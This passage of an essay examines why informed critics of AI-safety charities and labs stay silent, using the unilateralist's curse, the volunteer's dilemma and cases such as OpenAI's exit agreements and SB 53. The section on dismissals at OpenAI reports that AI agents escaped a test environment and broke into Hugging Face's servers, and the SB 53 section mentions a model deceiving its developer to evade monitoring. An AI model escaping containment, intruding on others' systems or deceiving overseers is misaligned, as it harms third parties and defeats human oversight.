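His remedy was for people to learn to voice agreement as comfortably as dissent, and he thought both sides should at least be public. But he preferred the synagogue's custom of keeping objections out of the appeal itself. That might work for members who meet every week, but a stranger who reads an appeal online may give before hearing any objection and never come back to look for one.

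### The most confident critic decides

Critics can publish harmful objections even if all of them care only about reducing existential risk. Suppose that five people know something unflattering about a charity, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. For N people who each have a chance p of making this mistake, the chance that somebody makes it is:

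1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

When any one of several people can take an action alone, whether it happens depends on the person who judges it most favourably. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and a person acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a person deciding alone will wrongly act about 16% of the time. With five people, at least one will do so about 58% of the time, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

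One of their possible examples is the publication of how a hydrogen bomb works. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced together the mechanism and printed it. The harm is clearer in the case of Australia's wild rabbits. Many people could have introduced them before 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do no damage.

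Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People who could act can first share their evidence and reasoning. If that is impossible, or if they still disagree, each can require a larger expected benefit before acting, because their own decision matters only when everyone else has decided against acting. Or they can defer to the group by following an existing rule, holding a majority vote or imagining how a vote would go. A critic could apply this advice by asking other informed people why they have not published and taking their answers seriously.

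It is hard for critics to correct for the unilateralist's curse without consulting each other. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, explains why. If somebody else is going to publish, a critic's own decision changes nothing, so the critic should consider only the case where nobody else does. In that case the others presumably think publication would be harmful, so the critic should keep quiet. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone keeps quiet whatever they think, and their silence is no longer a reason for a critic to distrust their own judgement. The solution is for each person who favours publishing to do so only some of the time.

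Suppose any one of fifteen people could publish a critique that is equally likely to be useful or harmful, and each correctly judges which it is 75% of the time. In this model, each person who favours publication should publish with a probability of about 15%. The results depend heavily on how the group decides.

| How the fifteen people decide | Chance that a harmful critique appears | Chance that a useful critique never appears |
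|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own judgement | 99% | Almost 0% |
| Each allows for the curse | 43% | 18% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Individual caution prevents many harmful critiques but also some useful ones. A vote works far better overall, but critics can hold one only if they know about each other. All these figures also assume that critics make mistakes independently. If five critics all relied on the same misleading budget, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one of them publishes will be closer to 10% than to 41%. A vote among them would then help much less.

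The unilateralist's curse may not fit criticism well, because a critic can correct or withdraw a post and the organisation can answer it, whereas Austin could not recapture his rabbits. Bostrom and colleagues expect the problem to be milder when an action can be reversed, although people may waste effort reversing it and the damage may happen first. Jonah S. added a correction to the 2010 post about the Singularity Institute more than three years later.

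A critique also does nothing until readers accept it, a point that a commenter made about writing in general under the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Publishing an objection therefore invites other informed people to share what they know, which is one remedy for the unilateralist's curse. There are important exceptions, because a reply may never repair the reputation of someone falsely accused of theft, and nobody can take back a technical detail that helps a careless company build dangerous AI.

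In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives another reason to worry less about ordinary mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Courts, markets and universities similarly rely on some people to put forward ideas and on others to attack them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he describes future AI as all three. This is a strong reason for caution about building an AI system alone, but a weaker one for caution about criticising a charity, because the charity and its supporters can examine the criticism before anyone acts on it.

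Deferring to the group can also protect a group that is wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless America's position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak, so Ellsberg would have kept them secret if he had followed an imagined vote among those people. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined voters could include outsiders. By the same reasoning, a critic who imagines a vote about a charity should include its donors as well as its staff.

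They also concede that their advice would make matters worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people usually are, because loyalty to friends and fear of losing funding or promotion hold them back. If that is true of informed critics, a useful objection may appear only because there are several of them.

Critics who insist on unanimity run the opposite risk, because any one of them can block a joint letter that would do good. If all five must sign and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the letter will fail about 41% of the time.

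### Alexander Kruel and MIRI

A critique is harder to answer or withdraw once the two sides have become enemies. Alexander Kruel, the donor who had written to well-known outsiders about the Singularity Institute in 2010, later wrote many critical posts about the institute and LessWrong. In 2014 he tried to stop, explaining in *Breaking the vicious cycle* (Kruel, 2014) that the debate was turning into a flame war and affecting his health. He said that he had never deliberately misrepresented anyone, but that his posts very likely contained misrepresentations because he had written most of them in a great hurry. He offered to put a reply from MIRI, of any length, at the top of any post.

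Luke Muehlhauser, who still ran MIRI, was not sure MIRI wanted to reply in this way. He described Kruel's criticism as an uneven mixture of fairly reasonable points, deliberate distortions and irrelevant personal attacks, such as quotations from things Yudkowsky had written at 16. Kruel disputed part of this, saying only two quotations on his page dated from before 2004. Kruel then deleted the page and a post about Yudkowsky's personality, and apologised for causing needless offence.

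Yudkowsky offered Kruel two options. Kruel could add a statement to his posts that called Yudkowsky decent and honest and expressed regret for quoting him one-sidedly, and Yudkowsky would then treat him as if they were starting over. Or he could delete his site and leave all related discussions, and Yudkowsky would stop mentioning him. If Kruel did neither, Yudkowsky would tell people who brought Kruel up that Kruel was pursuing a one-sided vendetta. One reader compared the proposed statement to the self-criticism that Stalin demanded.

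Kruel refused to delete the site, which also contained his photographs and posts about mathematics. He removed or edited many other posts, put an altered version of the statement on his "about" page and promised to add nothing negative to future discussions. Yudkowsky had no time to check the changes, but he accepted that they might be a good-faith attempt and agreed not to speak ill of Kruel unless he saw new evidence against him. He also agreed that the statement had to appear only on relevant posts.

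The quarrel grew partly because each side saw its own attacks as self-defence. Kruel said that many of his posts answered personal attacks by LessWrong members. One member replied that they had started criticising him on the site's behalf only after he had attacked it dozens of times.

The dispute also affected a doctoral student who had taken no part in it but whose thesis used Yudkowsky's ideas. The student commented that colleagues had looked Yudkowsky up, found what they called crazy quotes, and advised against citing him. The student traced at least one case to Kruel's pages, and reported losing "a month or two" finding ways to present the ideas as if they came from somebody else. In a later comment, the student added that some of the extra work had been necessary anyway, to deal with another philosopher who had written on the same subject.

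One student's lost weeks are a small harm, and no one knows how many other people dropped the subject after a similar search. But the case illustrates how criticism of a person can hinder work on an idea. Yudkowsky had written the quotations himself, so a critic could mislead readers about him just by leaving out everything else he wrote. Karnofsky thought misrepresentation was fairly easy to avoid, but Kruel's experience suggests that it is harder for someone who writes quickly during a quarrel.

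Some readers had found Kruel useful. One credited his writing with suggesting that MIRI and LessWrong needed more publications and more conventional standing, and with preparing people who warned about AI for the objections they would meet. Karnofsky had made similar complaints about MIRI's publications and endorsements, and Muehlhauser had accepted much of Karnofsky's criticism. When Kruel took down his posts to end the dispute, readers could no longer separate his fair points from his unfair ones.

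Heated criticism does not always lead to a feud. Constantin's post *EA Has A Lying Problem* quoted several effective altruists and argued that their remarks revealed a community that did not value honesty enough. Many readers disagreed. In *Response to Criticism*, Constantin (2017) praised them for responding to the arguments instead of starting a fight, and tried to answer them in the same way.

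### Which criticism people notice

Constantin's angry post attracted much more attention than some calmer ones. Another blogger had already been criticising the same organisations in milder language, and later complained that hardly anyone had responded. When he used harsher language, one reader thought the rest of the post was quite good but admitted remembering the accusation more easily. If critics learn that people ignore careful objections, they have a reason to write angry ones, even though readers may then remember only the anger.

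Alexander (2022), in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, noticed something similar on the EA Forum, where readers vote on posts. He joked that effective altruists enjoyed hearing how bad they were. He wrote, as a humorous impression rather than a count, that a careful post by a community leader might get 25 to 50 votes, while many of the most popular posts were criticism, and harsher criticism got more votes.

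The forum's voting system may exaggerate any such preference. In 2022 all ten of its highest-scoring posts were about the effective altruism community, although such posts received less than a third of all votes. Almost everyone can have an opinion about whether a charity paid too much for a building, whereas only specialists can judge a proof about AI. A post that interests more people collects more votes, stays on the front page for longer and therefore collects still more. Not all posts about the community are critical, but an attack on a well-known charity has the same advantage over a technical objection to its research.

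People do sometimes notice careful criticism, as they did Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute. In an exchange with Karnofsky, Naik compared four GiveWell or Open Philanthropy posts that he considered vague with four that made specific claims. The vague posts averaged four comments each and the specific ones about sixteen. Another reader objected that flawed or controversial posts attract comments while solid ones leave people with little to add. A comparison of eight posts that Naik chose himself cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that critics can attract readers with precision as well as anger.

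Paying attention to bad criticism can also harm the people it targets. Elmore warned that answering an attack feels like important work, especially on a public forum, even when something else would be more useful. *Focusing on bad criticism is dangerous to your epistemics*, a 2024 EA Forum post, argues that dwelling on poor objections can damage people's judgement. Both warnings come from experience and don't establish how often these harms occur.

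The wealthiest donors may leave the forums where criticism is published. *Evan Gaensbauer's Shortform* mentions Dustin Moskovitz's departure from the EA Forum and reports second-hand that other wealthy donors have nearly always avoided it. Small donors and job applicants are then the people most likely to judge an organisation by whichever attack has the most votes.

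## Why informed critics stay silent

Ozzie Gooen, who works on ways to evaluate projects meant to improve the long-term future, thinks that the people who could write great critiques generally stay quiet, and that those who do speak tend to have less to lose. People usually learn about an AI-safety organisation's faults by working for it, collaborating with it or sharing its funders, and each of these ties makes it riskier to speak. People with little to lose may also stay quiet if they expect someone else to criticise the organisation.

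### Waiting for somebody else

Suppose several people know about the same serious flaw in a charity, and one good post would be enough to tell the donors. Everyone who knows about the flaw wants the post to appear, but each would prefer someone else to write it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 and called it the *volunteer's dilemma*.

Suppose n people know about the flaw. Each gains b if anyone speaks, and anyone who speaks loses c, which is smaller than b. Someone who was the only person to know would speak, because b − c is positive. When two or more people know, each does better to stay silent if someone else is sure to speak, and to speak if everyone else is sure to stay silent.

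When the witnesses are all alike and cannot coordinate, the game has an equilibrium in which each stays silent with the same probability, q. At that probability, speaking and silence must be equally good on average, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better one. Speaking yields b − c for certain. Silence yields b unless the other n − 1 people all stay silent too, which happens with probability q<sup>n−1</sup>. So:

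b − c = b(1 − q<sup>n−1</sup>), which gives q = (c/b)<sup>1/(n−1)</sup>

All n people stay silent with probability q<sup>n</sup>, so:

P(nobody speaks) = (c/b)<sup>n/(n−1)</sup>

If speaking costs a fifth of what each witness would gain, c/b is 0.2.

| People who know | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
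| 100 | 2% | 20% |

When there are more witnesses, each is less willing to speak, and the effect is strong enough that the whole group becomes more likely to stay silent. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, nobody relies on someone else to speak, so each additional person makes publication more likely.

Real groups seem to produce a volunteer more often than Diekmann's equation predicts. When the economists Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith ran the game in a laboratory, people volunteered less often in larger groups, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all. The number of witnesses is therefore probably not the main reason for silence about charities. Even in the equation, the chance that nobody speaks never exceeds c/b. If critics who care about the outcome are nearly always silent, the drawbacks of speaking must nearly equal or outweigh the benefit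 they expect from it.

Even critics who want to prevent human extinction, and so ought to have an enormous b, have to allow for the chance that nobody will act on their objections. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher would give $50,000 to see a harmful project closed, but thinks a critique has only a 5% chance of closing it. The expected gain is $2,500. Gooen suggested that an employee who criticises managers might run a 3% risk of resentment, even if the managers seem very nice. If resentment would cost the researcher two years of work at $100,000 a year, a 3% risk of it costs $6,000 on average, so the researcher would do better to stay silent even as the only witness.

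The volunteer's dilemma also assumes that one critic's post is as good as another's. When critics know different things, a silent critic may be waiting for someone else to publish what only that critic knows.

### Friends, colleagues and a few funders

In 2023 Gooen described who in effective altruism was uncomfortable criticising whom. GiveWell's founders were not friends with the heads of the global-health charities they first evaluated, but most people who could evaluate an AI-safety organisation go to the same conferences as its staff, and they want to support their colleagues.

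One commenter, who had published several critiques and found it stressful each time, gave another reason why criticism is harder in this field. Projects aimed at the far future, unlike health programmes, have little evidence to argue about, so criticism tends to concern people's ideas and how well they seem to run things, which feels more personal. The commenter had spoken to many people who doubted the movement's focus on the far future but thought it unwise to say so.

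Gooen thought people were especially nervous about criticising funders. There were only a few funders, and they seemed to agree with each other, so upsetting one could feel like a lifetime ban from senior jobs in the movement. Gooen had worked in funding, knew many of the funders personally and respected most of them, but they still made him very nervous.

Inviting criticism does not necessarily make people feel safe giving it. Gooen had known several shared houses with official policies of asking victims of sexual abuse to speak up. Few did, so people in many of the houses assumed everything was fine. He later learned of serious incidents. One problem was that the victims did not trust the people who ran the houses.

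Other people had better experiences. An academic who runs a blog critical of effective altruism replied that the movement regularly invited him to speak at its events and that its members read his hardest arguments to the end. He found the movement more tolerant of critics than many other communities he belonged to. But he admitted that he had been frightened at times and had to watch how he spoke to get a hearing, and he did not want to speak for critics who raised different objections.

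Another commenter thought critics stay silent about AI safety because they expect little response, rather than out of fear. A well-qualified machine-learning researcher had recently published several posts criticising a central worry in the field, and they drew at most one or two thoughtful comments. Critics who expect to be ignored have little reason to take even a small risk.

These accounts don't show how common this fear is. Gooen ran some hasty Twitter polls, but warned that the answers came from his own followers and were very biased. People who already feel welcome are poor judges of whether others do, and Gooen recommended asking people on the edge of the movement, who have the most to lose or the least to gain by speaking.

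### The reception of *Democratising Risk*

The best-known complaint about pressure from funders concerns *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a paper about existential-risk research as a whole. The paper argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. Cremer and Kemp objected in particular to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered by far the most influential in the field.

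Cremer and Kemp described the reception of their paper, *Democratising Risk*, in an EA Forum post of the same name. They had written 28 versions and consulted more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half because they expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers judged the arguments fairly and improved them. Others accused the two of bad intentions, and some tried to prevent publication. According to Cremer and Kemp, these were often senior scholars, who largely feared that criticising the movement's central figures would offend important funders such as Open Philanthropy and cut off their money. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified, but said the disagreements had cost them sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors. Some readers told them privately that they agreed with the paper but did not want to be named.

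Funders replied in the comments. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said he was sorry the two had been through this and offered to find money for detailed critical work. Another grantmaker promised that the paper would not count against them or their institutions. A commenter speaking for Open Philanthropy was glad they had published and said that whoever had warned them about funders did not speak for the organisation. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, also wanted to fund critiques.

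One reader questioned this account. He or she thought the paper tried to cover too much and often asserted its case without arguing for it, and believed this explained most of the hostile reaction. The reader also asked what "tried to prevent" meant in practice and whether anyone had actually threatened to withdraw funding. Forum members later disagreed about whether a third writer, who had often quarrelled bitterly with the movement, had worked on an earlier draft, and whether that would excuse the reviewers.

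If the funders meant what they wrote, the senior scholars were wrong about them. The two critics would then have come under pressure without any threat from funders, because other people guessed what the funders wanted and acted on the guess. Funders can easily correct such a guess with a public promise, and these funders made theirs within days. But Cremer and Kemp had already taken the risk by then, and a critic who is still deciding whether to publish may not find the promises fully convincing. Funders reject most applicants, often without explaining why, so a critic who is denied a grant next year can't tell whether the reason was a weak application or the critique.

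Funders themselves may not always know whether they object to the quality of a critic's work or to its conclusions. In the comments, several people agreed that a funder should be free to stop paying for consistently bad work, but one objected that the two judgements are hard to separate. A fair-minded grantmaker might think a critic's work poor when a less committed reader would think it good.

### Why funders seldom criticise grantees

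Funders are among the best-informed critics, since they can read budgets and internal plans, but Gooen had very rarely seen one criticise an organisation in public. Usually their only public signal is that they do not fund it, and outsiders can infer very little from that.

Gooen thought that funders were also uncomfortable criticising others. The public gives people who attack the powerful more leeway than powerful people who attack the weak. Leaders are also short of time and heavily outnumbered, so one careless sentence could start an argument with hundreds of people. But they can still act in private. Gooen thought that saying little in public while holding this private power was catastrophic for trust, because people who rarely hear what a funder thinks of them still know that the funder can quietly ruin their plans.

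A commenter offered the simpler explanation that managers don't criticise employees publicly because they can dismiss them and would gain nothing from the criticism. Gooen replied that dismissing people is often difficult, and that managers stay quiet even about former employees who attack them unfairly. Funders can solve their own problem more easily, by declining to renew a grant without explaining why to small donors.

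Open Philanthropy's frank account of its first grant to MIRI is an exception, but the money must have made the criticism easier to accept. GiveWell has a similar advantage, as Gooen noted, because it mainly evaluates charities it already thinks are very good. A funder that wanted to describe a charity it had rejected would have much more trouble getting the charity's cooperation.

### Contracts that outlast the job

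Former employees are well informed and can no longer be dismissed, but they may still lose money if they criticise the company. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit agreements promising never to criticise it, and threatened to take away the vested equity they had already earned if they refused. For some, this was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in spring 2024, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

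The agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed. Outsiders who noticed that former employees said little against OpenAI therefore could not know that the company had made silence a condition of keeping their shares. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the agreements in *Vox* in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that the company had never actually taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promise. Its reversal shows how easily an employer can remove this deterrent once people know about it. Some observers still worried that OpenAI might exclude critics from the occasional events at which former staff could sell their shares.

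In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. The signatories asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline".

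Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. They had good reason to leave details out. Employees who are no longer barred from criticising a company must still protect its confidential information, so they may be free to say that it is careless but not to show how. Readers then cannot examine the evidence and have to decide whether to trust the accusers.

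Critics who have never worked for an AI company have signed no such agreement, but they can still face legal trouble. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that a nonprofit called Encode had accused OpenAI of intimidation. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, objected to a subpoena for his private messages. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing it, was behind the group's opposition. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a subpoena is a much greater burden for a staff of three than for a company with its own legal department.

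### What California's law covers

California's SB 53 (California, 2025), enacted in September 2025, has protected some whistleblowers at the most advanced AI developers since January 2026. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a danger, or use contracts to keep them quiet, if the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and results from a "catastrophic risk". The employees may also report breaches of the law's safety and transparency rules.

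The law defines catastrophic risk by much the same casualties, damage and kinds of danger as Anthropic's draft bill, but the risk need only be foreseeable and material, not imminent.

The law is fairly generous to an employee who gets to court. The employee need only show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must give the employee monthly updates and inform their directors at least once a quarter.

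But SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a similarly placed colleague who can investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect disclosures to the public, the press or outside evaluators such as METR. The law therefore makes some private criticism safer but does little for open criticism. It also leaves out AI-safety charities, unless they develop advanced models themselves. An employee's complaint that a charity is wasting donors' money on hopeless research would not qualify, because it does not concern a catastrophic risk.

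In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objected that the law leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and most ordinary staff, and does not clearly provide for damages or back pay. She thought few employees could show that a danger was grave enough to qualify for protection. She preferred Senator Charles Grassley's proposed federal bill, which would protect anyone in the industry who reported a possible danger or violation in good faith.

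Luskin made SB 53's definition of a serious safety incident look somewhat narrower than it is. The three kinds she listed all involve actual harm, but the law has a fourth that does not require it, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 53 also leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for employees it does not cover. Her main point still holds, because an employee who needs a lawyer to find out whether the law applies may decide not to report at all.

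### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

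*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news of the firings on 1 October, and that the three people dismissed published a four-page letter a week later. They denied both leaking to the press and any foul play in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify restricting outside evaluators, and wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak".

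Korbak, Balesni and Wang each reported hearing a different reason for their dismissal from OpenAI. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said this communication was part of his job. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the company objected to her opening an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

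Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. METR declined to comment.

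On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman to ask what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissing them. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) covered the letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and their presence does not show what anyone wrote.

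Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken rules about information, and OpenAI may have enforced those rules more strictly against people who talked to outsiders. When OpenAI defended the dismissals, it did not disclose enough for the public to tell. For the colleagues who remain, this uncertainty may matter more than the truth of either account. If they know only that three safety researchers lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders, they can't tell exactly which rule to avoid breaking, so they may stop talking to outsiders altogether, even when the company wants them to.

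SB 53 might not have helped Korbak or Balesni even if OpenAI had dismissed them for what they told METR. They may well have been the kind of employee the law covers, but the law protects reports to certain authorities, and METR is not one of them.

Warning the company can also achieve little. The lawmakers, citing *The New York Times*, wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

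### Lowering the cost

A community can largely solve the volunteer's dilemma by giving one person the job of speaking. If everyone knows that an evaluator will publish what it learns, other people no longer have to wonder who will go first and can tell the evaluator what they know. Gooen did something similar in private as a board member, when he saw it as a big part of his job to collect information that people did not feel comfortable telling the executive director. But an appointed critic needs an income, and if it comes from the field's main funder, the critic may hesitate to say anything the funder would dislike.

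Critics can also sign an objection together, which makes it harder to single one of them out. If this halved what each of ten people would lose by speaking out in Diekmann's equation, from 20% of the benefit to 10%, the chance that all ten would stay silent would fall from 17% to about 8%.

Funders can pay for critical work, as MacAskill and the head of EA Funds offered to do. A grant covers the weeks a critic spends writing, but not the friendships or future jobs the critic might lose. More funders would reduce the risk to future jobs, as Cremer and Kemp argued, provided that the funders decide independently. Suppose a critique has a 5% chance of turning any one funder against its author. With a single funder, the author has a 5% chance of losing all support. With two funders who decide independently, the chance falls to 0.25%, but if the second always follows the first, it is still 5%.

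Governments can ban retaliation and cancel contracts that require silence. They could extend SB 53's protections to charities and to people who talk to approved outside evaluators. But no law can make former colleagues answer a critic's emails or invite the critic to a conference. Critics of small charities probably fear being shunned more than being sued, and only the people in the field can decide not to shun them.

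Critics can protect themselves by publishing anonymously. Cremer and Kemp considered it, and the critics of Redwood and Conjecture published as Omega. But anonymity makes it harder for readers to judge whether the writer knows the organisation well or has a grudge against it, so the critique may have less effect. In the volunteer's dilemma, anonymity lowers both what a critic loses by publishing (c) and the benefit of the critique (b). If ten critics had a 17% chance of all staying silent, that chance falls to 3% if anonymity cuts c by nine-tenths and b by half, but rises to 36% if it cuts c by half and b by three-quarters.

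A trusted intermediary can make an anonymous objection more credible by checking the critic's identity and evidence, as journalists do with confidential sources. Readers then have to trust only the intermediary. If they can check the objection themselves, as with an alleged mistake in a published proof, they don't have to trust anyone. But when an insider reports that a director ignored a warning at a meeting, readers have to rely on the insider's word. More details would make the report more convincing, but may also reveal the insider to the director if only four people were in the room.

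## Norms for criticising a charity in public

A critic who has decided to publish must choose whether to warn the charity first, how much evidence to give and how strongly to word the accusation. The charity must choose what to disclose beforehand and how to answer. Most rules that make criticism more accurate also make it slower or harder to write, so they can stop critics from publishing true objections as well as false ones.

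### What a charity should disclose

In GiveWell's *Transparency, measurement, humility* (2007), Karnofsky argued that humility called for GiveWell to be open, because however much it learned, it could still be wrong and needed outsiders to correct it. He wanted charities to measure their results for the same reason, since a programme that makes sense to its staff may not work.

Some of Karnofsky's readers were not convinced. One pointed out that Bill Gates, Karnofsky's example of a donor who needed outside views, already had advisory boards and consulted many experts. Another predicted that a billionaire who asked everyone for advice would mostly attract fraud and poor judgement. A charity worker wrote that often the only sign of success was a client who came back years later. Karnofsky conceded that he had overemphasised the feedback foundations were missing. His other complaint was that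 individual donors could not learn what foundations knew. That complaint has held up better, because he later found that strangers' comments taught him little.

In August 2010, Jonah S. argued on LessWrong that the Singularity Institute should be more open, because people fool themselves more easily than they fool others, so a charity that has to convince outsiders is less likely to go wrong. Jonah S. thought that the institute explained too little and that donors should assume the worst about any charity that did so. They should save their money in a donor-advised fund until a more open charity appeared. Jonah S. also promised the institute $2,000 if GiveWell gave it two stars as a charity for donors interested in existential risk. Someone from the institute replied that GiveWell did not know how to assess such work and that the institute had no direct way of doing so either. Jonah S. agreed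 to consider other conditions for the donation.

Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain, defended the institute. The only concrete suggestion he could find in the post was that the institute should list its mistakes on its website, and he knew of no charity except GiveWell that did this. He compared the institute to the Manhattan Project, whose results nobody could have measured while it was still designing the bomb, whereas a tuberculosis charity could count the cases it prevented. He admitted that the institute looked bad if judged only as a charity that had no measurable results and had spent years on publicity before starting its main work. But he thought he had better evidence, from hundreds of posts explaining its ideas and years of dealing with its staff.

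Alexander also accepted that donors could encourage openness by giving only to open charities. But he thought this was an excellent time to break that good rule, because it would achieve nothing if AI destroyed the world. Jonah S. answered that donors first needed evidence that a gift to the institute would do enough good to outweigh the harm of rewarding secrecy. Jonah S. was very sceptical that such evidence existed, but added, "I may be wrong."

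Jonah S. had the better argument about the exception. Every charity that works on extinction risk can point to the same stakes, including one that makes extinction more likely, so donors can't use the stakes alone to decide which charity to excuse. Most donors also hadn't known the staff for years, as Alexander had. His comparison with the Manhattan Project is a reason to excuse a charity from proving its results, but not from publishing its accounts or its plans. The institute could have told donors in 2010 that it had no strategic plan, as Muehlhauser did two years later, without helping anyone to build a dangerous AI.

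Alexander was right, though, that Jonah S. had not said what the institute should publish, and donors who assume the worst will be too harsh. Suppose that 30% of charities are seriously flawed, and that 90% of the flawed ones and 70% of the sound ones disclose little. A donor who knows only that a charity discloses little should put the chance of a serious flaw at 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.49), or about 36%. The donor would learn more by asking for a particular document, such as last year's accounts, and seeing whether the charity refuses.

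Charities that disclose more also expose themselves to more criticism. In the discussion under *Request for Guidance*, by Vetted Causes (2025), Caroline Mills, a fundraiser, wrote that her animal charity published no estimate of its cost-effectiveness, essentially for fear of harsh reviews. The charity was preparing one, but two hostile reviews of other charities had made her hesitate. Charities might disclose more if they could rely on seeing serious criticisms before the public did.

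### The case for advance notice

Jeff Kaufman, a longtime effective altruist, argued on the EA Forum in 2023 that critics should give charities advance notice of serious criticism. Without it, he argued, a charity's staff must either drop their other work and answer over the weekend, or answer later, when most readers have already lowered their opinion of the charity and moved on. Kaufman thought a week's notice was usually enough, and that the critic could refuse every change the charity asked for and leave the argument for the comments. He praised one critic of the Happier Lives Institute for sending it a draft, because the institute's detailed reply then appeared at the same time as the critique.

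Lizka Vaintrob, who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum, wrote a guide with sample emails. A critic should tell the charity when the post will appear and whether it can still be changed, and can set a limit on the number of messages in advance. Vaintrob also explained that criticism of a charity's work goes wrong more often than criticism of an argument, because a critic can read the whole of a published argument, but staff usually know things about their work that an outsider does not.

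Karnofsky always shows a draft to the people he names, or to some of those whose views he discusses, unless they are outright adversaries. In *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, he said he tells them when he expects to publish and that they have no editorial control. He corrects mistakes and will wait for an agreed, reasonable time, but he won't write anything he believes to be untrue or unfair. The draft he showed Muehlhauser in 2012 followed this pattern. He found that he criticised more because the practice made criticism easier, by catching errors and protecting his relationships. He saw "essentially no case against" it. But charities had good reason to answer him politely because they wanted his recommendation or his money, an advantage that a junior researcher lacks when sending a draft to a possible future employer.

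### What notice costs

The blogger dynomight, in *Arguing without warning*, gives nearly the opposite advice. Critics should usually name what they are criticising, and they owe its author nothing else. Checking other people's work brings little glory, so there is already too little careful criticism, and each extra step required of critics will reduce it further. Private discussion can also leave readers worse off. If the author's answer satisfies the critic and the critic drops the objection, readers who had the same doubt never see the answer, and readers who would have rejected the answer never hear of the problem.

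Many authors do not reply to critics who contact them. dynomight wrote several times to ask for figures missing from an education study and heard nothing, and two better-known writers who took up the matter got no response either.

These points are strongest for published arguments, dynomight's main subject, and weaker for a charity's conduct, for the reason Vaintrob gave. A critic who sends a draft in advance can still publish the objection along with the reply, so giving notice need not keep the discussion private.

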